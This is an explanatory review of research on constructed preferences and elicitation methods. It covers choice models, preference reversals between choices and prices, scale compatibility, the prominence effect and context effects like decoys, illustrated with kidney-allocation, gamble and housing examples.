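# Constructed and context-dependent preferences, and how to elicit preferences given them

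## What a preference is and how it is elicited

Preference elicitation is the practice of asking people for choices, prices, ratings or rankings to learn what they prefer. Economists use it to put a money value on wetlands and cleaner air, and marketing researchers use it to forecast what buyers will pick. Physicians use a looser form of it when choosing a treatment with a patient. The theory behind these uses was long that people already have a ranking of the options and only have to report it. Around 1970, psychologists began to find that people rank the same options differently when only the form of the question changes. Many researchers now think that people often form a preference while answering, which the literature calls preference construction. On this view, the person who designs the questions influences the answers.

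In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed more than 400 laypeople pairs of imaginary patients and asked which of the two should get the only available kidney. The researchers composed one pair so that four attributes (the features on which the options differ) favour Patient A and four favour Patient B. A has waited nine years for a transplant and B seven, A could work 40 hours a week afterwards and B 30, A has no convictions for violent crime while B has two for serious violent crime, and A is of normal weight while B is underweight. B has four dependent children and A two, B would gain 15 years of life and A 10, B did not drink before the diagnosis while A had one alcoholic drink a day, and B has a 1% risk of rejecting the organ while A has a 2% risk.

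Hardly anyone outside a transplant unit has had to make such a comparison. A participant may care a great deal about children and about violent crime without ever having decided how many children outweigh how many convictions, but she still has to answer, in a session of 60 pairs. The difficulty comes from trade-offs, which some pairs don't involve. In one of these, Patient A would gain 25 years compared with B's 15, has a 1% risk of rejection compared with B's 10%, and is at least as well placed on the other six attributes. Anyone who agrees on which direction is better for each attribute can choose A without weighing one attribute against another.

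### From a ranking to a choice probability

Economic theory starts from a preference order, which ranks all the options in some set and allows ties. A footnote in *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) gives the two standard conditions. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Completeness is more demanding than it looks. In the kidney survey, it requires the participant to have a ranking, or a definite tie, for every pair of patients the researchers could describe.

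A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the numbers follow the person's preference order. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) states the condition as u(A) ≥ u(B) if and only if the person prefers A to B or is indifferent between them. This requires transitivity, because no set of numbers can represent preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. At this stage only the order of the numbers has meaning, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 100, 5 and 1, and neither set measures pleasure.

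Nobody can observe a preference order directly. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring it from behaviour. If a person takes A when she could have had B, the observer concludes that she ranks A at least as high as B. Economists call this revealed preference. Surveys apply the same inference to hypothetical options, using what people say they would choose instead of what they buy.

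People sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions, which makes it harder to infer their preferences from their answers. In the experiments that Rieskamp and colleagues review, participants who see the same pairs of gambles twice typically change their choice on about a quarter of them, at least when the gambles have roughly equal expected value. In a 1951 experiment covered in the same review, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee asked people to accept or refuse simple bets, and raised the amount to be won step by step. The participants' rate of acceptance climbed along a smooth S-shaped curve, whereas a person with fixed preferences who made no errors would refuse every bet up to some amount and accept every bet above it.

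The random utility model builds that curve into the theory. Each option has a systematic value V, and each time the person chooses, a random error adds to it or takes from it; she then picks whichever option has the higher total. The systematic value is a weighted sum of the attributes:

V(A) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here x₁ is the amount of the first attribute that option A has, and β₁ is its attribute weight, the value that one more unit adds. To get a probability out of this, the researcher has to assume something about the errors. If they are independent of each other and all follow the same extreme value distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the result for two options is the logit formula:

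P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B)]))

The probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between the two values, V(A) − V(B). When the difference is zero, the person chooses each option half the time. As it grows, the probability of choosing A approaches one along an S-curve like the one Mosteller and Nogee saw. Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals V(A) − V(B), which Keswani and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry model.

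Take the pair of patients above and a participant who gives weight to three attributes only. The weights here are invented for the illustration.

| Attribute | Weight | A minus B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent children | +0.4 per child | 2 − 4 = −2 | −0.8 |
| Years of life gained | +0.1 per year | 10 − 15 = −5 | −0.5 |
| Violent crimes | −0.8 per crime | 0 − 2 = −2 | +1.6 |
| Sum, V(A) − V(B) | | | +0.3 |

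The probability that she gives the kidney to A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)), or about 57%. If each crime counted −1.2 instead of −0.8, the sum would be +1.1 and the probability 75%.

Doubling all three of the original weights leaves the trade-offs unchanged, since one crime still offsets two children and one child is still worth four years of life. But the probability rises from 57% to 65%, and halving the spread of the errors would have exactly the same effect. A researcher therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether a person cares more about everything or makes fewer errors. The absolute size of a fitted weight means little unless it is compared with the other weights.

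In practice, researchers know the attributes and the answers, and estimate the weights that make those answers most probable. Pooling different people's answers can hide how consistent each person is. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran a similar survey with five attributes. In one pair, the first patient would gain 25 years, had two elderly dependents and could work 10 hours a week. The second would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependent, could work 30 hours a week, had waited two years longer and was overweight. About 63% of the answers were for the first patient, which corresponds to a value difference of 0.54 in the logit formula. But that share could arise because each person chooses the first patient 63 times in 100, or because about 63% of people always choose the first patient and the rest always choose the second. To tell which,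 researchers have to ask the same person the same question repeatedly.

### What the answers must satisfy

An error term can explain random variation in people's answers, but if the answers measure a fixed preference order, they should not shift systematically with features of the survey that are unrelated to the options. Theorists have turned this into several requirements, four of which matter for anyone who designs or judges an elicitation.

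Procedure invariance is the principle that equivalent response formats should yield the same order of preference, whether the person answers with a choice, a price, a rating or a match. Slovic compares this to weighing objects. One can put two objects on a pan balance and see which side goes down, or put each in turn on a sliding scale and read off its weight. Both methods give the same order, as they must if they are to count as measuring weight. Under procedure invariance, a person who chooses gamble A over gamble B should not ask a higher price for B. Researchers call that pattern a preference reversal, and *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) attributes it chiefly to a failure of procedure invariance.

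Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the options yield the same preference order. In a standard illustration, which the legal scholar Claire Hill uses, a man named Smith favours a treatment when he hears that it cures 80% of people and thinks less of it when he hears that it fails to cure 20%. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, accepts that "irrational" is a fair word for Smith but denies that it fits preference construction in general. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, hold that invariance underlies the whole rational theory of choice. Without it, the treatment could rank high under one wording and low under another, and a utility function could not assign it a single number.

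The remaining two requirements concern the other options available. The weaker form of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the order of A and B not depend on what those options are. R. Duncan Luce's stronger version, the one economists usually mean, also requires the ratio of A's choice probability to B's to stay the same. If a person chooses A 57% of the time and B 43% of the time when she sees only those two, the ratio must stay at 57/43 in any larger set. The logit model satisfies this requirement. With more than two options, each option's probability is its exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the options. Dividing A's probability by B's cancels the sum and leaves exp(V(A) − V(B)), which contains no term for any other option.

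People may have good reason not to behave like this. If a Patient C who equals B on everything the participant weighs is added to the kidney pair, the logit formula lowers A's share from 57% to 40% and gives B and C 30% each. A participant might more sensibly treat B and C as one kind of patient, still choose A 57% of the time, and split the other 43% between B and C. That would break the ratio rule. It could also reverse the order of A and B. If B had started ahead by 55% to 45%, the same split would leave A with 45% and B with about 27%. Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, using the example of a choice between a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. According to Rieskamp and colleagues, economists responded with random utility models in which the errors of similar options are correlated.

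Regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot raise the share of an existing option, is harder to give up. In the example with the twins, A's share could fall to 40% or stay at 57% when C is added, but a rise to 65% would break the rule. Allowing correlated errors does not make such a rise possible, because a random utility model draws utilities from one joint distribution, whichever options are offered. Whenever A has the highest utility among A, B and C, it also has a higher utility than B, so A cannot be chosen more often with C present than without it. A reliable violation of regularity therefore counts against all random utility models, not just the logit formula.

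### Ways of asking

Five elicitation methods account for most of the research:

- In a pairwise comparison the person sees two options and picks one, as in the kidney surveys.
- In a discrete choice experiment each person makes a series of choices among options that the researcher has composed from attributes, so that the answers allow an estimate of the attribute weights.
- For willingness to pay, the person names the largest sum she would give for something (or, in the selling version, the smallest sum for which she would part with it).
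- For a rating, she scores each option by itself on a scale, for instance of attractiveness.
- In matching, the researcher leaves out one value and the person fills in the figure that would make two options equally good.

To get a ranking from any of these, a researcher needs a rule of inference. With choices, the rule is revealed preference. With prices and ratings, the option with the higher figure ranks higher. With matching, the researcher compares the participant's answer with the actual value. Suppose the researcher blanks out the years of life that Patient A would gain. The participant in the worked example would write 7, because at 7 years the sum in the table is zero. A would actually gain 10 years, which is more than the participant needs for a tie, so the researcher infers that she would choose A. If procedure invariance holds, a direct choice gives the same order, apart from random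 error.

Willingness to pay can also be used to value things that nobody sells, through a method called contingent valuation. The interviewer asks people to imagine a market for, say, better air quality and to state what they would pay. Slovic reports that economists had been using this method for more than 25 years when he wrote. Respondents may know well what a new computer costs, but they have probably never bought better air quality.

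### Where the answers come from

Researchers disagree about what these methods measure. *Preference Reversals* (Tversky and Thaler, 1990) illustrates three positions with a story about baseball umpires. The first umpire says, "I call them as I see them." In this view, values exist, as body temperature does, and people perceive and report them as best they can, possibly with bias. The second says, "I call them as they are." In this view, people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." In this view, eliciting values often creates them. Tversky and Thaler judged that the research on preference reversals fit the third view best.

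The literature since then contains four positions, which do not correspond exactly to the umpires' views. To compare them, suppose a participant gives the kidney to Patient A on Monday and to Patient B on Thursday, having learned nothing new about either.

Many economists would say that she has a settled preference and that at least one of the answers misreports it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, write that economics is distinguished by explaining most behaviour through "stable, well-defined preferences" and rational choices consistent with them. Preferences can still change on this view. In the version that Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) use in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, a person's true preferences may shift between blocks of trials but stay the same within a block, so if she answers the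 same problem differently within a block, the difference is random error. A researcher who holds this view asks the participant more questions until the errors average out.

Others hold that the preference exists but that the participant may not know it yet. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in a note quoted by Hill, point to work that extends the idea that people learn probabilities over time to learning about their own utility functions. On this account, her early answers are poor evidence because she is still finding out how much a child or a conviction matters to her. After enough practice, her answers should settle on a preference she had all along. Economists call a version of this view the discovered preference hypothesis. Its proponents would trust Thursday's answer over Monday's, provided that she had done some serious comparing in between.

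A third group divides preferences into two kinds. Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar, has argued that people have some inherent preferences and construct others to suit the situation. Inherent preferences are dispositions to like or dislike a thing regardless of how the question is asked. The participant might have a lasting aversion to giving a scarce organ to a violent offender, but have made up her rate of exchange between years on the waiting list and hours of work on the day. We would then need to examine which attributes changed her mind.

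The fourth position is the constructive view, best known from Slovic's 1995 article. Slovic writes that when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off "some 'master list'". They may start from one salient figure and adjust it, go by the most important attribute, cancel whatever the options have in common, or disregard small differences. They may also bring in a new consideration that favours one side, or rearrange the problem until one option looks better in every respect. Which of these they use depends on the time they have, the form of the answer and the wording, among other things. The participant may have gone by the convictions on Monday and by the number of children on Thursday. On this view, neither answer is an error, because there was no earlier ranking for the participant to misreport.

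Hill accepts that people may well have a ranking when they choose, but she thinks it belongs to that context and will almost certainly change with the next one. She thinks it is rational to live without a complete and stable ranking. David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, had gone further in 1991 and suggested that there may be no quantity for people to maximise, because they pursue many goals that do not share a common measure.

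*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring preferences to architecture, the building of a set of values. The older view treated it as archaeology, the uncovering of values already there, which a survey could damage but not shape. On the constructive view, the person who runs a survey is responsible for the shape of the values it helps build. The paper therefore proposes a "building code" that lists the faults that can enter while people construct a preference and gives guidelines for avoiding them. The guidelines depend on whether the survey is meant to help design something or to predict what people will do.

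## Asking for choices, prices or ratings

The best-known evidence that the response format can decide which option comes out on top is from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets such as this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (the safe bet)
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (the long shot)

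A bet's expected value is its average payoff over many plays. The safe bet's expected value is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot's is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94, so the average payoff gives no reason to prefer either.

The students first chose the bet they would rather play from each of six pairs. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safe bet 51% of the time but priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. In 42.5% of all cases, a student chose the safe bet but put the higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal occurred in only 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that careless slips would have produced both kinds of reversal about equally often. The students also did not seem indifferent between the bets. On a scale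 from 1 to 4, their average rating of how strongly they preferred the safe bet was 3.10 when they later reversed that preference and 3.06 when they did not.

In a second experiment, 66 students chose from 49 pairs and then named the most they would pay to play each bet. Choices and prices depended on different features. The more the long shot could lose compared with the safe bet, the more students chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82 across the pairs), but this had no effect on their prices. The relative size of the long shot's prize correlated with pricing the long shot higher (0.55) but not with choices (−0.03). Reversals were less frequent with these buying prices than with the first experiment's selling prices. On average, students in the first experiment asked $3.56 more than expected value for the long shots, while those in the second offered four cents less than expected value,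 although the bets were not the same.

### Real money and sceptical economists

In a third experiment, 14 students actually played the bets. They sold them through a procedure designed by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. Collins and James (2015) describe this procedure and simple choice as the two methods that researchers usually compare. The player names the lowest price she would accept, and a roulette wheel produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise she plays it. Her price affects whether she sells, but not how much she is paid if she does. If the bet is worth $4 to her, asking for $7 only makes her turn down offers of $5 and $6 that she would rather have accepted.

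Eleven of the 14 students still reversed, and the experimenter then tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how someone could exploit them, and two refused to change anything. Economists call this kind of exploitation a money pump. Suppose a student chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $7. The experimenter sells her the long shot for $7, swaps it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buys the safe bet from her for $3.80. She now owns neither bet and is $3.20 poorer, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

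*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran the game for ten weeks. Players used their own money, at 5 to 25 cents a chip, and 44 people completed 53 games. The biggest win was $83.50 and the biggest loss was $82.75. Players chose between the bets in ten favourable and ten unfavourable pairs, then priced each of the 40 bets separately. When they had chosen the safe bet from a favourable pair, they priced the long shot higher 81% of the time.

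Lichtenstein and Slovic included the unfavourable bets to test another explanation, that gamblers might ask high prices because they would rather play than sell, or because they think it good bargaining. Both motives would lead them to offer little to get rid of a bad bet. But of the players who chose the long shot from an unfavourable pair, 76% then offered more to get rid of the long shot than to get rid of the safe bet. This figure is less reliable than the 81%, since Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out about a third of the unfavourable pairs, mostly because the player had treated one bet as good and the other as bad.

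The table gives reversals as a share of the times people made the choice in the column heading.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| Students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| Students, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, real favourable bets, selling prices | 81% | 10% |

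The economists David Grether and Charles Plott did not believe that preference reversals mattered for economics. Slovic recounts that in 1979 they listed 13 criticisms and possible artefacts that would make reversals irrelevant to economic theory. One was that the experimenters had been psychologists, which might have led participants to behave oddly. Grether and Plott paid incentives, controlled for income and task order, let people say that they were indifferent, checked for bargaining habits and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. They even reported that incentives made reversals stronger, although later theorists have questioned the measure behind that comparison. In 1982, the economist Robert Reilly put the money on the desk in front of participants and raised the possible losses. Reversals became somewhat less frequent but were still substantial in number.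 They disappeared only in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

### How the format changes the weights

Slovic also describes a test that he, Tversky and Kahneman used in 1990 to find out which answer produces the reversal. Suppose a student chose the safe bet but priced it at $3.80 and the long shot at $7. The researcher asks her to choose between each bet and a sure amount between those prices, say $5. If she takes the $5 over the long shot, she overpriced the long shot. If she takes the safe bet over the $5, she underpriced the safe bet. If she prefers the long shot to $5 and $5 to the safe bet, her choices are circular, because she originally chose the safe bet over the long shot. Only 10% of the reversals were circular, and overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is too high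 to agree with the choice, and Slovic warns against assuming that the choice is the true preference.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people overprice long shots because, when asked to name a sum, they start with the prize, which is already in dollars, and usually adjust it down too little for the odds and the possible loss. The long shot's $16 prize needs a large adjustment, while the safe bet's $4 needs hardly any. One student defended his price by saying that it was less than half the prize, although his chance of winning was only 7 in 36.

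In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky proposed a more general principle, scale compatibility, which says that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. They reasoned that converting one scale into another takes effort and can introduce errors, and that the scale of the answer draws attention to attributes that share it.

They tested this first on predictions, where taste plays no part. They showed 77 students the previous year's market value of 12 large American companies, in dollars, and each company's rank by profit. Half predicted each company's next market value in dollars, and half predicted its rank by market value. The dollar figure carried 64% of the weight in the dollar predictions and 32% in the rank predictions. In some pairs, one company had the higher earlier market value and the other had the better profit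 rank. Students predicting dollars put the company with the higher earlier market value ahead 72% of the time, and students predicting ranks did so 39% of the time.

Starting from the matching number and adjusting too little could explain that result, so Slovic and colleagues ran a version in which nobody had to name a number. Another 78 participants saw pairs of imaginary students. In each pair, one student had the better letter grade in one course and the other had the better class rank in another course. Half of the participants predicted which student would get the higher grade in history, and half predicted which would get the higher rank, which is practically the same question. The group asked about grades picked the student with the better letter grade 56% of the time, and the group asked about ranks did so 49% of the time. The difference is small, but adjustment from a starting number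 is unlikely to have caused it.

Scale compatibility implies that reversals should become rarer when the prizes are not money. With prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. Since some reversals remained, compatibility between money prizes and money prices cannot be the whole cause. Scale compatibility also implies that reversals can occur without risk. Asked to choose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants took the earlier payment. When they stated the immediate cash sum they would accept in place of each, 75% priced the later payment higher.

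Units do not explain every gap between formats. Slovic takes one example from *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988), in which people compared two highway safety programmes. Programme X saved more lives than Programme Y but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% took X. Other groups did a matching task, in which one of the four figures was missing and they had to fill it in so that the two programmes were equally attractive. The researchers inferred choices from these answers. If someone gave X a cost below the actual $55 million, for instance, they inferred that the person would choose Y. Only 4% of the inferred choices favoured X.

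The three psychologists called this the prominence effect: the most important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching. Their explanation was contingent weighting, which lets the attribute weights depend on the response format. Adapted to the weighted sum used for the kidney patients, the idea looks like this:

V(A, r) = β₁(r)x₁ + β₂(r)x₂ + … + βₖ(r)xₖ

The letter r stands for the response format. The participant who leaned towards Patient A put a weight of −0.8 on each violent crime. If violent crime is her most prominent attribute and its weight drops to −0.4 in a matching task, B's two convictions add 0.8 to A's side instead of 1.6, which only cancels out B's two extra children. She then writes that A must gain 15 years, as many as B, instead of 7. A would gain only 10, so the researcher infers that she would choose B, although in a direct choice she still favours A.

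Tversky, Sattath and Slovic thought that people can choose using a qualitative argument. Picking the option that is better on the most important attribute is easy to do and to justify to others. Matching requires people to work with quantities. In experiments that Slovic published in 1975, people first adjusted pairs of options, such as typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until they considered the two options equal. Later they chose one option from each pair. Their choices should have split about evenly, but they tended to take the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important.

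Julie Irwin and colleagues found a similar reversal when they asked people about cleaner air and a better computer, with 41% choosing the air but putting the higher money value on the computer. People have nobler reasons for choosing clean air, but they have some idea of what a computer upgrade costs.

Ratings can also imply different preferences from choices or prices. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose, or judged how strongly they preferred one option, than when they gave money values or matched the options by adjusting one until both were equally attractive. Ratings fell in between. Ratings of bets resemble choices between them, because both depend mainly on the probabilities.

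### Seeing one option or both

Most comparisons of choice with price change both the question people answer and how they see the options. People who choose see both options together, while people who name a price or give a rating usually see one at a time. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said that his assessment of the long shot changed when he saw it alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something".

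Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist, has shown that presenting two options together or separately can reverse which one people value more, even if they answer with a price both times. In his best-known example, one set of dinnerware has 24 intact pieces. A larger set has the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who see both sets offer more for the larger one, but people who see only the smaller set offer more than people who see only the larger one. Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 24 pieces is a lot, but anyone can see that broken pieces are bad. People take the number of pieces into account once they have another set to compare it with.

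A researcher who finds that ratings and choices disagree should check whether people saw the same things on the screen in both tasks. Answers can still differ between formats when people see the options together. In the highway problem, people who filled in a missing figure gave answers that disagreed with the choices people made, even though they had both programmes in front of them.

### Hard comparisons as a rival explanation

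Some economists accept these findings but deny that preferences change with the format. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that people have stable underlying preferences but find some comparisons much harder than others. In one of their examples, a phone plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one at $10.95 a month and $4.45 per gigabyte, because the monthly fees are nearly the same. The $10.95 plan is harder to compare with one at $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte, because it is cheaper only for someone who uses less than about 7.4 gigabytes a month, and few people can see that at a glance.

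In the model, a person is uncertain what each option is worth to her and gets a noisy signal about which of the two is better. The precision of the signal increases with this ratio:

|v(x) − v(y)| / d(x, y)

The numerator is the difference in value between options x and y, and d(x, y) measures how dissimilar their attributes are. If the difference in value is the same in two pairs of options, the pair with larger trade-offs is harder to compare. Comparisons are easiest when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect.

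In a choice between two options, a weak signal makes answers noisy without favouring either option, but it can bias prices. Suppose a person prices a bet by going through a list of sure amounts and saying, for each one, whether she would take it or the bet. When the bet is hard to compare with the amounts on the list, her answer moves towards the middle of the list. The safe bet is almost the same as a sure $4, so she prices it accurately. The long shot is hard to compare with any amount between zero and $16. If it is worth about $4 to her and the middle of the list is $8, she will price it too high. She then chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher, even though her preferences have not changed.

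If this is right, changing the units should eliminate reversals. Shubatt and Yang had people value bets by stating a probability of winning instead of a sum of money, and the overall reversal between choices and valuations disappeared. Reversals for delayed payments also disappeared when people answered with a length of time. When people faced the same choice between two options again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves if the trade-offs were hardest than if they were easiest.

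Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, warns that the data behind such models often pool answers from many people, which can make differences in taste look like difficulty comparing options. In one snack experiment, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If these were one person's choices, and they depended only on how much more she liked one snack than another, the last figure would be at least 84%. The lower figure could mean that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. It could also arise with nobody unsure, if 61% of people prefer KitKat to fruit snacks and the rest put fruit snacks first. Si found that differences between people explained two existing datasets, one on snacks and one on the similarity of images, better than difficulty did.

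This weakens the evidence for complexity that comes from pooled shares. It weakens the evidence from repeated questions less, because a person who answers the same question in two ways is inconsistent whatever other people like. Shubatt and Yang also report that differences between people cannot fully explain their results. Nor can such differences explain preference reversals, since Lichtenstein and Slovic compared each student's choices with that student's own prices.

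### What separates the two accounts

Simple carelessness can't explain why reversals run mostly in one direction, but the pattern is consistent with both scale compatibility and a pull towards the middle of a price list. Reversals disappear when people answer in probabilities, but this doesn't decide between the two explanations. We would expect it under scale compatibility too, because people answering in probabilities should give more weight to the odds and less to the prize.

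When people price bets in money, they tend to overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones. Shubatt and Yang found the opposite pattern when people answered in probabilities. A pull towards the middle produces both patterns, because it raises low values and lowers high ones on whichever scale people use. Extra weight on the prize does not explain why people would undervalue bets they are likely to win.

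Other results are hard to explain without a change in weights. Participants predicting history grades and those predicting history ranks saw the same pairs, so the comparisons were equally difficult, and neither group used a scale with a middle. The highway problem is even harder to explain by complexity. Unbiased noise moves choices towards an even split, so if 67% chose X, we would expect at least that many to favour it without noise. Yet the matching answers implied that nearly everyone preferred the other option. Shubatt and Yang do not include this effect among the regularities they set out to explain.

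Difficulty therefore probably explains much of the error when people price bets and delayed payments, and less of the gap between choosing and matching. If noise were the only problem, a researcher could trust choices and collect more of them, but if choosing itself gives the main attribute extra weight, more choices will only give a more precise estimate of the inflated weight.

### Picking a format

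Choices are the natural format when people will later face the same options side by side. Respondents can compare the options attribute by attribute, and their errors are less likely than pricing errors to favour one side. The main danger is the prominence effect, especially when people must trade lives, safety or the environment against money.

Prices make sense when somebody needs a sum of money, for instance to set compensation. They are a poor way to rank options that include amounts of money, because respondents will give those amounts too much weight. Whether to ask for a buying or a selling price depends on who would own the thing in the real decision, and results from the bets suggest that selling prices will exaggerate the appeal of a large, unlikely gain. Matching gives an exchange rate, such as years of life per conviction, in a single answer, while choices would need many questions.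 However, matching may understate the importance of the attribute that people care about most. Ratings are quick and fall between choices and matching, so they are a reasonable compromise if respondents can see the whole set before they start.

Asking in a second format is worth the extra time if people must trade one clearly dominant concern against money or some other quantity, since answers differ most between formats in those cases. It adds little when one option is at least as good as the others in every respect.

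When two formats give different rankings, the researcher should first check the direction of the reversals. Reversals that go both ways about equally often suggest error, and repeating some of the questions will show how much. If they mostly go one way, the sure-amount test can show whether the prices of one kind of option are out of line with the choices. The researcher can also ask for answers in other units, such as probabilities or months. If the disagreement then disappears, the money scale caused it on either account, and the money values should not determine the ranking.

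It also helps to show respondents their two answers and ask which one they stand by. Six of the 11 students who reversed with real money changed an answer after little persuasion, so many people will regard the conflict as a mistake. The experimenter pushed the others harder and harder. A survey should not do this, because an answer given under pressure may reflect the interviewer's preference. Some people will defend both answers, like the student who told Lichtenstein and Slovic that he used a different model for each task and would not change either. Averaging his answers would produce a ranking that he never expressed, so it is better to report both results and say which conclusions depend on the format. In the highway problem, the most important conclusion does, since an agency would fund Programme X if it had asked only for choices and Programme Y if it had asked only for matches.

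## Choosing which options to show together

A researcher who asks people to choose must also decide which options to show together. People's preference between two options sometimes changes because of the other options shown, which psychologists call a context effect. The three most studied are the attraction, compromise and similarity effects.

Take someone who is looking for a flat and cares only about its size and the commute. Flat A has 60 square metres and a 40-minute commute. Flat B has 40 square metres and a 20-minute commute, at the same rent. If each square metre is worth 0.05 to her and each minute of commuting costs her 0.05, both flats have a value of 1, and the logit formula predicts that she will choose each half the time. Now add one of three other flats:

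- Flat C has 50 square metres and a 50-minute commute. It is worse than A in both respects, but it is bigger than B. C is a decoy, A is its target and B is the competitor.
- Flat D has 80 square metres and a 60-minute commute, which puts A in the middle.
- Flat E has 62 square metres and a 42-minute commute, so it is nearly a copy of A.

The shares in this table are invented.

| Flats shown | A | B | Third flat |
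|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% | |
| A, B and the decoy C | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| A, B and the extreme D | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| A, B and the near-copy E | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The attraction effect is the rise in A's share when C is present. The compromise effect is the rise in A's share relative to B's when D makes A the middle option. In the similarity effect, all of E's share comes from A.

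Only the attraction row violates regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot raise the share of an existing one. But a logit model with fixed weights can't produce any of the last three rows, because it keeps A and B tied whatever other options are shown. When C is added, it predicts 42% each for A and B and 16% for C. When D or E is added instead, it predicts a third for each flat.

Random utility models with correlated errors can explain the similarity row, because they let similar options take more choices from each other. The same correlation makes the compromise row harder to explain. D is more similar to A than to B, so it should take more choices from A, but in the table it takes more from B. No random utility model can explain the attraction row.

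### The first experiments

In 1977, Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) refuted it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera films and television sets, each described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a decoy for the cheaper beer (the target), such as one that cost $1.80 and was rated 40. Many of the decoys, like this one, tied with the target on one attribute and were worse on the other. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, although students chose the decoys themselves only about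 2% of the time.

Decoys that were worse than the target on its weaker attribute, like the beer with a rating of 40, added 13 points. Decoys that fell between the two original options on the target's stronger attribute, like a beer at $2.20 with a rating of 50, added only 4, which could have been chance. A beer rated 30 worked no better than one rated 40. This is evidence against the explanation that a decoy widens the range of quality and makes the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller, because a rating of 30 widens the range more.

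Huber and colleagues also suggested that students might assume the decoy was a popular product and conclude that other people like that kind of beer. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, found support for this idea in tests with beer, cars and television sets. They also linked the size of the effect to six other variables, including how much people knew about the product and how similar the decoy and target seemed.

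Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who can't decide pick the option they can best justify. A decoy gives them a reason to choose the target, since the target is obviously better than the decoy. A middle option is also easy to defend to people whose tastes one doesn't know. Simonson used this second argument to predict the compromise effect before testing for it.

Simonson gave 372 students a series of choices and told some of them that their class would evaluate their answers. When students chose between two beers, 31% picked the one priced at $1.90. Its share rose to 43% when the choices included a decoy that it dominated (beat or tied on both attributes), and fell to 19% when they included a decoy that the rival dominated instead. Replacing a rival's decoy with an option's own decoy raised that option's share by about 17 points more among students who expected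 to be evaluated. That fits the theory, but the prospect of evaluation hardly changed the compromise effect, which he had expected to grow as well.

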